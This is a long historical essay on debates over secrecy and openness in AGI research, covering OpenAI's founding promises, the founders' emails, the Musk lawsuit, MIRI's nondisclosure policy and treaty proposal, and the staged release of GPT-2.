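In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) disputed both the hard takeoff and the usefulness of the download. He expected the first human-level AI to need computing power that only a few institutions had. The winner of the race would already be using that power fairly efficiently, so neither its hardware nor its efficiency was likely to increase explosively afterwards. The AI would also need more knowledge, which it could gain only by interacting with the world.

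He offered some biological evidence against Alexander's extra zero. Mammal brains vary in volume by a factor of about 10,000, but a measure of how many links separate their neurons stays at roughly 2.6. Larger brains have more connections per neuron, so an AI modeled on them might become harder to expand as it grew.

If Hibbard was right, secrecy would do little to protect people, because a small careless team could not run what it downloaded. He had argued in 2003 that a large team could not hide its computers, and he thought governments could find and stop secret projects if enough of the public demanded it. But a large company or a government could itself be careless, and his solution depends on politicians acting against some of the most powerful organisations in the world.

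His argument also undermines OpenAI's promise. If only a few institutions can run human-level AI, publishing the code does not give everyone such an AI. Hibbard accepted this and expected a few large AIs to earn money, buy more computing power and pull further ahead. He wanted openness so that the public could inspect them. He most feared that companies would use AI to covertly persuade people in ordinary conversations on behalf of advertisers and politicians. Trade secrecy had helped Volkswagen get away with lying about what its emissions software did. Because secrecy could hide such lies, Hibbard asked how anyone could know that Dr. Good was good.

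Goertzel replied four days later in *Transparent AGI* (2016), posted on his blog, The Multiverse According to Ben. He accepted that it might be safer to leave any particular AGI with a well-chosen group. He also saw a reasonable case for secrecy if AGI depended on one simple trick and people trusted the group that knew it. But he expected AGI to require years of work combining many components. He thought the secrets of such a system would leak anyway, because employees of large companies change jobs.

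Goertzel also thought openness would change what people built. Many kinds of expert would work on an open system, including on parts no company needed for its business, and would notice risks that people with a commercial goal might overlook. He therefore expected a choice between a worse AGI owned by a closed group and a better one owned by nobody. He admitted he had no "simple, knockout argument" for this.

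The argument about leaks is weaker than it looks, because even a temporary lead can leave time for safety work. The argument about quality was a guess, and one of Goertzel's examples later weakened it. He cited OpenAI as evidence that well-funded groups would work in the open, and said big companies could not buy its backers because the backers were already rich. Within three years, however, OpenAI had created a company to raise money from investors.

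### Did OpenAI make the race worse?

Benjamin Hoffman, who wrote about philanthropy and AI risk, argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017) that OpenAI did harm whether or not its research was any good. If the research was bringing superintelligence closer, he wrote, OpenAI had given DeepMind a close competitor, whereas DeepMind's lead had previously been comfortable enough for it to stop and check its work. He added that by publishing, OpenAI helped other groups catch up, some of which might care less about safety than OpenAI or DeepMind did.

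Hoffman thought it more likely that neither laboratory was working on anything close to superintelligence. In that case, he thought, sharing the research was good, but OpenAI was drawing money and attention away from people who worked directly on the safety problem. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy had just awarded OpenAI the largest grant it had ever made, larger than its recent grants to MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and two similar organisations combined. Karnofsky was to join OpenAI's board.

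The founders' emails support part of the charge about racing. On launch day Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's recruits "massive counteroffers", and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk urged his colleagues to work with a "high sense of urgency". Publishing also helped DeepMind directly. In July 2017 OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, reported that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's published algorithms to teach simulated bodies to run and jump. None of this shows that DeepMind took fewer precautions, which is what would make the race dangerous.

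### "For recruitment purposes"

On 2 January 2016 someone sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay and asked for his counterarguments. Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder. Sutskever replied within an hour without offering any counterarguments. He summarised the essay's argument that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind.

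He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in its name meant everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He called sharing everything "definitely the right strategy" in the short and possibly medium term, and the only reason he gave was recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

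Sutskever's position is consistent, because publishing does less harm while AGI is far away. Bostrom discussed much the same policy that year and warned that a group could adopt it without committing to anything. Sutskever had also changed what the promise meant, so that a founder could keep the science secret forever and still call OpenAI open, provided that everyone eventually benefited.

Other messages show how much recruiting mattered. Musk told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent", and Brockman wanted the launch announcement to appeal to the researchers they hoped to hire. OpenAI first offered its founding team salaries of $175,000, then raised them to $275,000 the day after the launch. Facebook was paying one candidate about $800,000 a year, much of it in shares. Researchers who accepted OpenAI's offers must have wanted something besides money, probably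 including the freedom to publish. In January 2018, though, Brockman wrote that OpenAI did not encourage its staff to write papers and that pay was almost the only reason it lost people.

The founders disclosed part of the policy. In March 2016, when a fact-checker at *Wired* asked if OpenAI was giving away all its research, Brockman drafted an answer saying that this was the best approach for now but might not be later, for example if a technology was dangerous. Musk approved the draft, which did not mention recruiting.

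### Computing power, and a new reason to close

In early 2016 Sutskever still thought that the main obstacle to OpenAI building AGI was a lack of ideas. In an email to Musk that February, which OpenAI released in December 2024, he wrote that powerful ideas came from top people and that massive computer clusters "play a less important role". This belief favoured openness while the team was small, because publishing helped attract the people who would have the ideas.

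He changed his mind during 2017. In June he reported that researchers could now run a single experiment on hundreds of processors, so a laboratory needed 10 to 100 times as much hardware as before to compete. A month later he wanted to increase OpenAI's stock of graphics processors, the chips that train most AI models, from 600 to 5,000 as soon as possible. OpenAI (2024) said that the founders had realised AGI would cost billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a nonprofit could raise. By then OpenAI had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

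In January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher who had moved to Musk's car company Tesla, wrote to Musk that if OpenAI could not seriously compete, its open research might be "making things worse" by helping Google for free. He argued that Google could copy any published advance almost immediately and run it at a scale that OpenAI could not afford. Musk had already written in July 2017, after reading about China's plans for AI, that the Chinese would do "whatever it takes to obtain what we develop", and suggested this might be a reason to change course.

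These arguments are about who wins, and they do not depend on a hard takeoff or on how difficult AI is to control. The need for computing power weakened Alexander's case for secrecy, because a careless person could do less with published ideas, but it gave OpenAI a competitive reason for secrecy that it had lacked in 2015.

### The Charter

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to provide public goods, which at the time included publishing most of its AI research. But it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce that publishing in future, and to make it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards. Altman had sent Musk a draft of the charter a week earlier, and Musk, who had left the board in February, replied that it sounded fine.

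This policy applied the idea of differential progress to publication. It was also far from Altman's 2015 promise that all the work would be available to everyone. The clause did not specify how serious a concern had to be or who would judge it. It also did not mention competition, so outsiders could not easily tell a safety decision from a commercial one. That problem arose within a year, when OpenAI withheld its language model GPT-2.

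To address the kind of race that Hoffman feared, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. According to Tech Brew's summary of a *New Yorker* investigation, Dario Amodei made this promise his main safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019, then found out that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any merger with such a project.

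### Musk goes to court

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, and his complaint called the company "a closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). On 5 March, the founders still at OpenAI published Sutskever's email in a response. OpenAI wrote that Musk had understood the mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI", and quoted his reply, "Yup", as proof.

The main text of the post ended the quotation just before the words about recruitment. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) published the fuller passage on his blog the next day. The email is strong evidence that Musk knew in 2016 that OpenAI might stop sharing its science, but it is no evidence that the researchers who joined because of the public promise knew this. Those researchers had more reason than Musk to feel misled.

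The case that went to trial was mostly about money. Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and he accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business without telling him. In an April filing, OpenAI (2026) listed the four of his original 26 claims that remained against it: unjust enrichment, breach of charitable trust and two kinds of fraud.

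On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, agreed and dismissed the case. The time limit was three years, according to Fortune (2026). The verdict form published by The Decoder (2026) shows that jurors answered only the questions about timing, so they did not decide what the founders had promised or whether they broke those promises.

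Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The judge suggested that appealing would be difficult.

### What people predicted

| Forecast | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Altman, 2015: OpenAI's work will surpass human intelligence, and all of it will be open | OpenAI keeps its most capable models closed |
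| Sutskever, January 2016: OpenAI should share less as it gets closer to AGI | It did |
| Hibbard, 2016: only a few institutions will have the computing power for the first human-level AI | Consistent with events; a few companies train the most capable models |
| Goertzel, 2016: an open AGI movement may beat the big technology companies, as Linux has in some areas | It has not; the strongest models are proprietary |
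| Sutskever, July 2017: within three years robotics is solved, AI proves a long-standing theorem and consistently wins programming contests, and convincing chatbots exist | Too early; none of the first three had happened by July 2020 |
| Sutskever, July 2017: AGI can ultimately be built with less than $10 billion of hardware | Leading companies have spent far more than this |
| Brockman, January 2018: OpenAI is on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years | It did not |
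| Brockman, January 2018: AGI can really happen within ten years | The period ends in January 2028 |
| Musk, December 2018: without a dramatic change in execution and resources, OpenAI has no chance of mattering beside Google | OpenAI raised billions and became a leading developer, so nobody tested the forecast |

### Alexander reconsiders

In August 2026, in a footnote to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander explained that he and others had opposed OpenAI's plan to be open because they "didn't know about compute, training, or scaling yet". They had assumed AI would consist of algorithms that could simply leak, so that anyone who obtained an AI could become a leading laboratory. He found the actual situation less frightening, because people who download a model can use it but cannot improve on it.

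Here he gives up the third premise of his 2015 essay, that a careless team can carry on from where a careful one stopped. In the essay he thought more simulated neurons might be enough to turn a cow-level AI into a human-level one, but he described adding them as changing a number in the code and did not consider that it might cost billions of dollars. Hibbard pointed out the need for scarce computing power in 2016, three months after the essay, though even Sutskever was then telling Musk that ideas mattered more.

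Alexander's correction applies to frontier AI but does not rule out every danger from downloadable models. In the same essay, he notes that anyone can retrain a downloaded model to hack, even if its makers trained it not to. He also writes that nobody yet knows how to align AI, so his second premise still stands. The cost of computing power also does not stop a careless developer who can afford it, which was the case that worried Sutskever in 2016.

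## 2013 to 2025: MIRI publishes, stops publishing, then campaigns

The Singularity Institute had long been reluctant to release ideas that might help someone build AGI. After becoming MIRI in 2013, it published mathematical research for several years, then made most of its work private, and finally asked governments to restrict everyone's research. Its leaders believed throughout that AGI could kill everybody, but they lost confidence that they could make it safe themselves.

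### Mathematics in public

In 2013 MIRI cut back its public outreach to concentrate on mathematical research into alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. In its 2014 research agenda, MIRI asked how a reasoner should behave when it is part of the world it reasons about. A chess program can treat the board as separate from itself, but an AGI would be smaller than its surroundings and would have to predict its own behaviour and that of any successor it built.

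MIRI's best-known result from this period is logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published it in 2016. The method simulates a market in which a share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, so the share's price serves as a probability. It sets prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

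This was the main reason for thinking the work safe to share. Anna Salamon, by then a MIRI board member, said logical induction involved "no practical engineering at all", but that MIRI had tried "paranoidly" to make sure it was not dangerous before releasing it. By one account, the decision took almost six months. So even in its open period, MIRI did not publish automatically. *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*, from the same year, acknowledged that public output lagged behind private research in one area, partly because MIRI had too few people who could write technical papers.

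Openness also helped MIRI find researchers, donors and critics. Its leaders later said they had not closed most of their research years earlier because it would have meant losing these benefits. By 2018 that loss seemed bearable because a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico had helped make AI safety more respectable, many other people were doing outreach, and MIRI had more money.

### The 2018 policy

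In November 2018 MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, announced a policy he called "nondisclosed-by-default" in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. MIRI would keep most new results private unless its staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

The policy accompanied a new research programme, begun in 2017. Most modern AI relies on gradient descent, which gradually adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors. MIRI thought this produced systems too opaque to align, and was writing software to test ideas for an alternative whose workings people could understand. Soares did not expect the alternative to compete with existing methods soon.

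His first reason for secrecy was that a successful theory of alignment might also speed up progress in AI capabilities. Some discoveries are like interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers so that users know how large an error might be. It makes calculations more reliable but no faster, and he thought MIRI should spread any discovery like that as widely as possible. Other discoveries are like probability theory, which cannot classify pictures by itself but was central to the development of machine learning. If MIRI's ideas were more like probability theory, publishing them might eventually help someone build a dangerous AI.

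Soares thought nobody could tell in advance which kind of discovery MIRI would make, because an insight's consequences might take five or ten years to appear. He therefore wanted to delay publication, possibly for a very long time.

Soares thought publishing was more dangerous if AGI was decades away, contrary to the usual argument that secrecy matters more as AGI gets closer. If existing methods were about to produce AGI, nobody would have time to turn MIRI's abstract ideas into better AI, so publishing them would do little harm. MIRI's staff disagreed about how long was left, and Soares would not commit to a policy that was safe only if AGI was close. He was considering ideas that others might not find for many years, while Bostrom had considered ones that would spread by other routes before they mattered.

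Another reason, Soares reported, was that many researchers held back from having ideas whose hazards they had not yet considered. Limiting themselves to ideas that were certainly safe to share ruled out many that were only probably safe, possibly including most of the important ones. Researchers said they thought more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group, since they could have an idea first and judge its hazard later.

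The evidence for this was weak because it consisted of researchers' impressions of short retreats. MIRI later wrote that much of the energy at such retreats presumably came from their novelty and fixed length, which a permanent policy cannot reproduce.

Soares also thought that privacy helped people focus, though he did not consider this a major reason by itself. They could develop an unfamiliar way of thinking without constantly translating it for outsiders or worrying about how it looked. He compared MIRI's work at the time to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who understood a great deal about electromagnetism before James Clerk Maxwell expressed it in a few equations, and he thought most scientists could wait for the equations. Few AI researchers were using logical induction, and many readers of MIRI's papers misunderstood why it had written them.

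He expected the costs to be "substantial":

| Cost that Soares expected | His response |
|---|---|
| Attracting and assessing new researchers becomes harder | Work hard to offset some of it |
| Other safety researchers miss useful ideas | Not very worried, since early results were of little use to them |
| MIRI gets less feedback from outsiders | Probably accept in full |
| Donors find it harder to judge the work | Probably accept in full |
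| Keeping secrets takes effort and strains relationships | Probably accept in full |

Outside feedback deserved more weight. A new theory with few practical demonstrations depends heavily on criticism, and Soares acknowledged that outsiders had to judge MIRI's progress mostly by abstract arguments. But openness had not brought MIRI much useful criticism. One participant in a later discussion recalled that Paul Christiano and Wei Dai, who had both engaged seriously with the earlier work, basically said they did not see why it would succeed, without showing that it would fail.

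When MIRI's Rob Bensinger posted the announcement on LessWrong as *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), readers raised further drawbacks. One pointed out that many of the people who would make breakthroughs were not yet researchers and used MIRI's papers to find out whether they were suited to the field. A student working on ways to limit an AI's side effects feared writing a dissertation that duplicated results MIRI already had. Another reader argued that several independent teams were less likely to overlook the same fatal flaw. A fourth, though, recognised the problem of inhibited thinking from biosecurity, where people avoid discussing defences in public because doing so might give attackers ideas.

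### Research closure

Yudkowsky had set out a more general standard in 2017 in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which MIRI did not release until 2022. It describes what an organisation would need before anyone could trust it to build AGI. One requirement is research closure, the ability to keep what the project learns about building AGI from spreading. Operational security is a separate requirement, because a project that publishes nothing can still have its work stolen. The others include trustworthy leadership, a commitment to the common good and enough resources. MIRI said in 2017 that it knew of no project that met them all.

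MIRI thought the most plausible route to a good outcome was for one careful project to build a limited, well-understood AGI and use it to end the period in which someone else could destroy the world. That project would need a long lead, for the reasons Bostrom had given, and publishing its methods would shorten that lead.

In 2021 Yudkowsky explained why he thought a project could not simply wait until AGI was near to stop sharing its research, as Sutskever had proposed for OpenAI. If a laboratory waited until its system was obviously going to become AGI, he argued, almost all the prerequisites would already be public, and a rival might need only three more months. He described levels of disclosure, from a quiet internal result to an announcement, a paper, the code and finally the trained model, with each step leaving less time before AGI and earning the researcher more prestige.

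He therefore wanted laboratories, DeepMind in particular, to let researchers keep discoveries private without losing pay or promotions. He also wanted them to divide sensitive work among small groups, because he thought that if 150 employees knew an idea, some would eventually mention it to outsiders in casual conversation.

This is a stronger case for secrecy than an argument about any single paper, because it takes account of how results accumulate. But it holds only if a careful project is ahead and closure preserves its lead without removing the outside scrutiny that might show the project isn't careful. Yudkowsky listed trustworthy leadership as a separate condition, which research closure makes harder for outsiders to check.

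### What the private programme achieved

At first, MIRI reported "steady and significant" progress. It had aimed to hire about ten research staff by the end of 2019, and by that December it had hired eight, with a ninth due to start in February. Secrecy had not stopped MIRI from recruiting, but its effect on hiring is hard to judge because the new programme could use software engineers as well as the unusual mathematicians MIRI had needed before, and MIRI was spending much more to find people. According to MIRI's review of 2018, it spent about $170,000 on internships that year and held eight workshops for computer scientists, from which one participant had joined full-time.

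The review also shows how the policy made MIRI harder to assess. Garrabrant had predicted how much progress the public research would make in five areas in 2018, on a scale where 1 meant limited progress and 3 meant modest progress. He predicted 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, and scored the results at 2, 1, 1, 2 and 2. But more of the work stayed private than he had expected, so MIRI warned readers not to treat the scores as a measure of its overall progress. It made no public predictions for 2019 because it did not know what it would disclose.

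Soares also said he had solved the original version of a problem MIRI had worked on for years, which was how an AI can trust a successor at least as capable as itself. The paper was still unpublished when the review appeared, so readers could not check his claim.

In December 2020 MIRI announced in *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the new programme had produced less than it had hoped. Soares wrote that the private project he was most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Work was going too slowly given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. He did not know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue the research.

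Outsiders can conclude that secrecy did not make the research fast enough by MIRI's own standard. Soares had predicted that secrecy would speed it up significantly, which could be true only if the work would otherwise have gone even more slowly. But this does not show that secrecy caused the failure. If research this ambitious had a 10% chance of success in private and a 15% chance in public, it would fail 90% of the time in private and 85% in public, so a single failure is almost no evidence about which policy is better.

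Outsiders also cannot tell whether the hidden ideas were dangerous, since a theory that fails to align an AI may still help someone build one. But the announcement described the failed approach only in general terms, so other researchers could not learn which ideas to avoid or look for the mistake that Soares could not identify. Secrecy has this drawback even when the research fails, and Soares did not list it in 2018.

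Funding suffered less than he had feared. In 2020, MIRI received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy and spent a little over $7.4 million. Having a few large donors made it easier for MIRI to work without showing the public much.

### Taylor's account

Jessica Taylor worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and contributed to logical induction. Taylor (2021), *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, described life at MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a closely connected training organisation. She recalled that MIRI became very secretive in 2017, as its leaders came to expect AGI sooner. Researchers were not supposed to ask one another what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. Instead, they were to talk to an executive, who would put people with similar projects in touch.

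Taylor said that people also discouraged her from writing a blog post estimating when AGI would arrive, on the grounds that open discussion might bring it closer. She had a psychotic breakdown in October 2017. She attributed it to several causes, including psychedelic drugs and over a year spent among people who encouraged her to believe that simple acts such as writing a blog post could destroy the world.

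Others disputed parts of this. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, mainly blamed a group outside MIRI that was hostile to it, and the group's drug use. Taylor rejected this explanation. Soares accepted that she was reporting her memories truthfully, but felt she had misunderstood several of their conversations. Vanessa Kosoy, a MIRI research associate, found it "very extreme" to treat the mere existence of a secret project as too dangerous to mention.

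Defenders of the rule compared it to practice in armies and intelligence agencies, which tell employees only what they need to know. This limits the damage when somebody makes a mistake, and does not imply that anyone is untrustworthy. Taylor answered that an employee could have said "I am working on something secret" without saying what it was. This seems right, as it would be very hard to learn anything about AI just from knowing which colleagues had secret projects. Another participant, who had done classified work, added that military secrecy may lead people to hide mental illness because they fear losing their security clearance.

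The rule also conflicted with the reasoning Soares later published. He wanted researchers to share ideas freely inside MIRI and to assess an idea's hazards only before releasing it. Taylor had left before that policy was announced, so her account is evidence of how MIRI's secrecy began, not how it worked after 2018.

In a follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), Taylor argued that secrecy hides the evidence people need to judge whether it is justified. She recalled that Soares told her the pieces needed to build AGI were probably already available, and that he would not explain because that would be dangerous, but encouraged her to work it out. Soares replied that he had not thought this very likely and had not expected either of them to produce a working design. Taylor could not tell at the time whether her employer had dangerous knowledge or only acted as if it did.

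Her argument shows that an organisation cannot use its secrets as evidence of its own importance, though MIRI may still have had something to hide. One remedy would be to let a few independent people inspect the work and report whether the secrecy was warranted.

### Others face the same choice

In 2022 Conjecture, a London alignment company, adopted a formal policy on information hazards. Its chief executive, Connor Leahy, had co-founded EleutherAI, which gave its models away. The policy divided information into three levels: secret, for named individuals; private, for a defined group; and public, for everyone. Conjecture published the rules, so outsiders could see how it decided what to share even if they could not see the results.

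A wider dispute began in 2023 over interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model. This research might show whether an AI is deceiving its users, but might also show engineers how to build a better one. H3, a new model design, was a recent example of the second use. Its designers tested it on a task based on "induction heads", parts of language models that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Anthropic's researchers had published work on these parts as a contribution to safety.

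Soares wrote in April 2023 that he still supported interpretability research, but that researchers should stop publishing if they learned enough to significantly advance the most capable models. The same month, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan argued that there was no general answer to whether researchers should publish. They proposed that researchers publish findings widely unless the findings had high potential to improve capabilities, in which case researchers should show them to a few trusted people first.

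This is more practical than a single rule for the whole field, because much interpretability work explains older or smaller models and gives engineers little to use. But researchers must still estimate the effect of their own discoveries before anyone else has seen them. H3 also shows that the harm is hard to measure, because its designers used an idea from safety research, but language models continued to improve mainly by other means.

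### MIRI goes public

As recently as 2021, Yudkowsky doubted that frightening the public would help. He thought that it might delay AGI by a few months or a couple of years, that there was no plan for using the time, and that officials might respond by trying to build AGI first.

In 2022, MIRI began to share more of its views on strategy and risk, largely because its own research had stalled. Bensinger explained that its leaders were less confident about the best path and now thought success was more likely if more people discussed the problem candidly. Yudkowsky and Soares also had fewer projects that were a better use of their time. MIRI had not decided that its private ideas were safe to release.

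In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. By January 2024 campaigning had become MIRI's strategy. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2024), wrote that alignment research was very unlikely to move fast enough to prevent human extinction. If he was right, more time was worth having even with no solution in sight, because there would otherwise be no chance of finding one.

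Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. It became a *New York Times* bestseller, according to MIRI's announcement of its proposed agreement. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, MIRI cited the book as partial evidence that it could succeed at something new. Its private research had never given donors such evidence to assess.

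### A rule for everyone

The book's website includes a draft treaty, and MIRI's governance team published a revised version that November as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of AI training runs and ban dangerous AI research, while letting people keep using current AI.

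MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement explains that a limit on training is not enough, because better algorithms and hardware reduce what it takes to build a dangerous AI. If algorithms became twice as efficient each year, then after five years a training run at the legal limit would achieve as much as one 32 times larger does today. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or stop the research behind these improvements.

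*Article VIII* of the draft treaty restricts several kinds of research, including:

- better methods of creating the most advanced models, if they improve capability or efficiency
- ways to train AI across scattered computers or on consumer hardware
- forms of AI other than machine learning
- advances in making AI chips.

Under *Article IX*, each country would penalise anyone who did restricted research and set up a secure system for reporting and containing accidental discoveries. This goes further than a ban on publishing, because a researcher could not lawfully pursue these subjects even in private. Someone who found a better training method by chance would report it through the secure system instead of posting it online.

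MIRI's 2018 rule applied only to MIRI, so it did little about the unilateralist's curse. A rule for everyone addresses this problem, but it also burdens people who never accepted MIRI's view of the danger.

The third category might have covered MIRI's own 2017 programme, which looked for an alternative to gradient descent. It would also affect Goertzel, whose projects combine several kinds of AI. If a safer form of AI exists outside current methods, a ban on looking for it could delay that safer form as well as dangerous ones. MIRI would presumably answer that nobody can yet tell a safe new approach from a lethal one. In 2018, Soares said something similar about his own research.

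The hardest part of the proposal is deciding which research to ban. One of the drafters said in an online discussion that they did not yet have good answers about the details. The November version added a list of permitted activities so that researchers would know what they could safely do. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a study of how governments might detect violations, distinguishes banned research from controlled research, which would be legal but monitored, but does not settle what belongs in each group. A committee would have to decide, and critics worried that political pressure would lead it to allow too much.

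Taylor's objection applies to this committee too. The committee might need secret technical evidence to show that a subject is dangerous, and citizens would then have to trust its judgement. A treaty offers some protection that MIRI's private rule did not, because countries that distrust one another would check each other's claims.

MIRI argued for technical secrecy while publicising the danger. The two are compatible, since a reader can learn that AGI may be lethal without learning how to build it. But governments also learn from the publicity that AGI would be extraordinarily powerful, which was Yudkowsky's worry in 2021. MIRI is relying on them to treat this as a reason to stop together. Its *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* discusses smaller steps that would only make a later halt possible, but recommends against settling for them because the situation is already out of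 control.

### How the forecasts turned out

| Forecast | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| MIRI's leaders, around 2017, as Taylor recalls: AGI is probably less than 20 years away | The period ends around 2037 |
| Soares, 2018: nobody on the team expects the new research to die soon | He and Yudkowsky gave it up as their main focus by December 2020 |
| Soares, 2018: the privacy policy will significantly speed up MIRI's research | Nobody can check this without knowing how an open programme would have gone |
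| Bourgon, 2024: alignment research is very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent extinction | Unresolved; methods for aligning models are still imperfect |
| Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in the conference version of the agreement: it would be technically sufficient if implemented at once, but the political will does not exist | No government has adopted it, so its sufficiency is untested |

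## 2019 to 2022: GPT-2 is withheld, copied and released

In February 2019, three months after MIRI announced that it would keep most of its research private, OpenAI withheld a finished AI model, GPT-2, because people might misuse it. GPT-2 had learned to predict the next word in a text by training on 8 million web pages. It could continue almost any opening for a page or more, though users often needed several attempts to get a good result. OpenAI published a much smaller version of the model and a paper about GPT-2, but withheld the full model, the training code and the data.

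Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online AI magazine The Gradient, opposed OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He believed that no AI laboratory had previously refused to open-source its work on safety grounds. The decision gave the first practical evidence of how long one laboratory could delay a technology and what anyone would learn during the delay.

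### Four releases in nine months

*Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the harms OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive posts on social media, and automated spam and phishing. All of these are deliberate misuses of the model. In May, OpenAI announced a staged release, in which it would publish progressively larger versions and study the effects of each. It measured size in parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights.

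| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the version released | Situation at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | OpenAI describes the full model but does not share it |
| May | 355 million | OpenAI starts sharing the two larger versions with chosen partners |
| 20 August | 774 million | OpenAI has spoken to more than five groups that have replicated GPT-2 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | Three other groups have already released models of about this size |

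OpenAI looked for signs of misuse online. It also considered how easily different users could get coherent text from each version and how soon others would publish something similar. Four universities and institutes studied the larger versions under contract, examining whether readers believed the text, how extremists might use it, what biases it contained and whether software could detect it.

OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported a Cornell study in which 72% of one group found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had chosen some of the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would, and its articles would probably have seemed less credible without that selection.

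In a later Cornell survey, people gave the 355-million-parameter version a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* cited the small final increase as a reason to publish the full model. This argument relied on marginal risk, but a developer that compares each version only with the previous one can justify releasing almost anything in small enough steps.

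OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but in August OpenAI had estimated that a practical system might need 99.9% or more. Suppose 1% of a website's posts are machine-written, and a detector classifies 95% of both human and machine posts correctly. Out of 10,000 posts, it would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones but also flag 495 that people wrote, so more than four in five of its flags would be wrong.

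Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could use GPT-2. After further training on suitable texts, it produced propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism. Outside such tests, OpenAI found people discussing its use for spam and phishing but "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is weak reassurance, because OpenAI had also found that the text was convincing and hard to detect, and because models as large as the full GPT-2 had been freely available for less than three months.

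### The case against withholding it

Many people dismissed the announcement as a publicity stunt, according to *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a LessWrong discussion of the episode. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model while refusing access to academics. It also said OpenAI had published a list of general risks instead of a rigorous assessment.

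Any laboratory would find this kind of suspicion hard to avoid. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford thesis based partly on 42 interviews with AI researchers, Toby Shevlane explained that a laboratory that claims to have built something dangerously new is also claiming a breakthrough. Other researchers therefore heard OpenAI's warning as a boast.

Zhang thought the model was too weak to be dangerous. OpenAI's showcase story about the discovery of unicorns mentioned their "distinctive horn" but then said they had four horns each. He also argued that secrecy suits destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, but not deceptive ones, such as Photoshop, which lose most of their power once everyone knows about them. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fake media was easier to produce than ever, and that people relied on social media for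 the truth more than ever. Zhang's argument also works less well for spam, which can succeed even if nearly everybody recognises it.

The EFF was more concerned about research. Academics routinely built on published language models, and it feared that other companies would treat OpenAI's decision as permission to stop publishing them. It also objected to the phrase "responsible disclosure", which OpenAI had borrowed from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw in a program may keep it secret until its maker has fixed it. No company could fix the public's willingness to believe fake news, and in February OpenAI had not said when it would release the full model.

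OpenAI had already conceded that it was not sure the decision was right and that other researchers could reproduce the model, but it wrote that the field would eventually have to decide when to withhold results. A senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, said that progress was very fast and that if norms did not start to change while the idea still seemed like a joke, "we're not going to be ready to change them in five years". Google had just described a related model and listed writing long, realistic articles among its exciting uses, so OpenAI's staff also wanted to shape the discussion before Google did.

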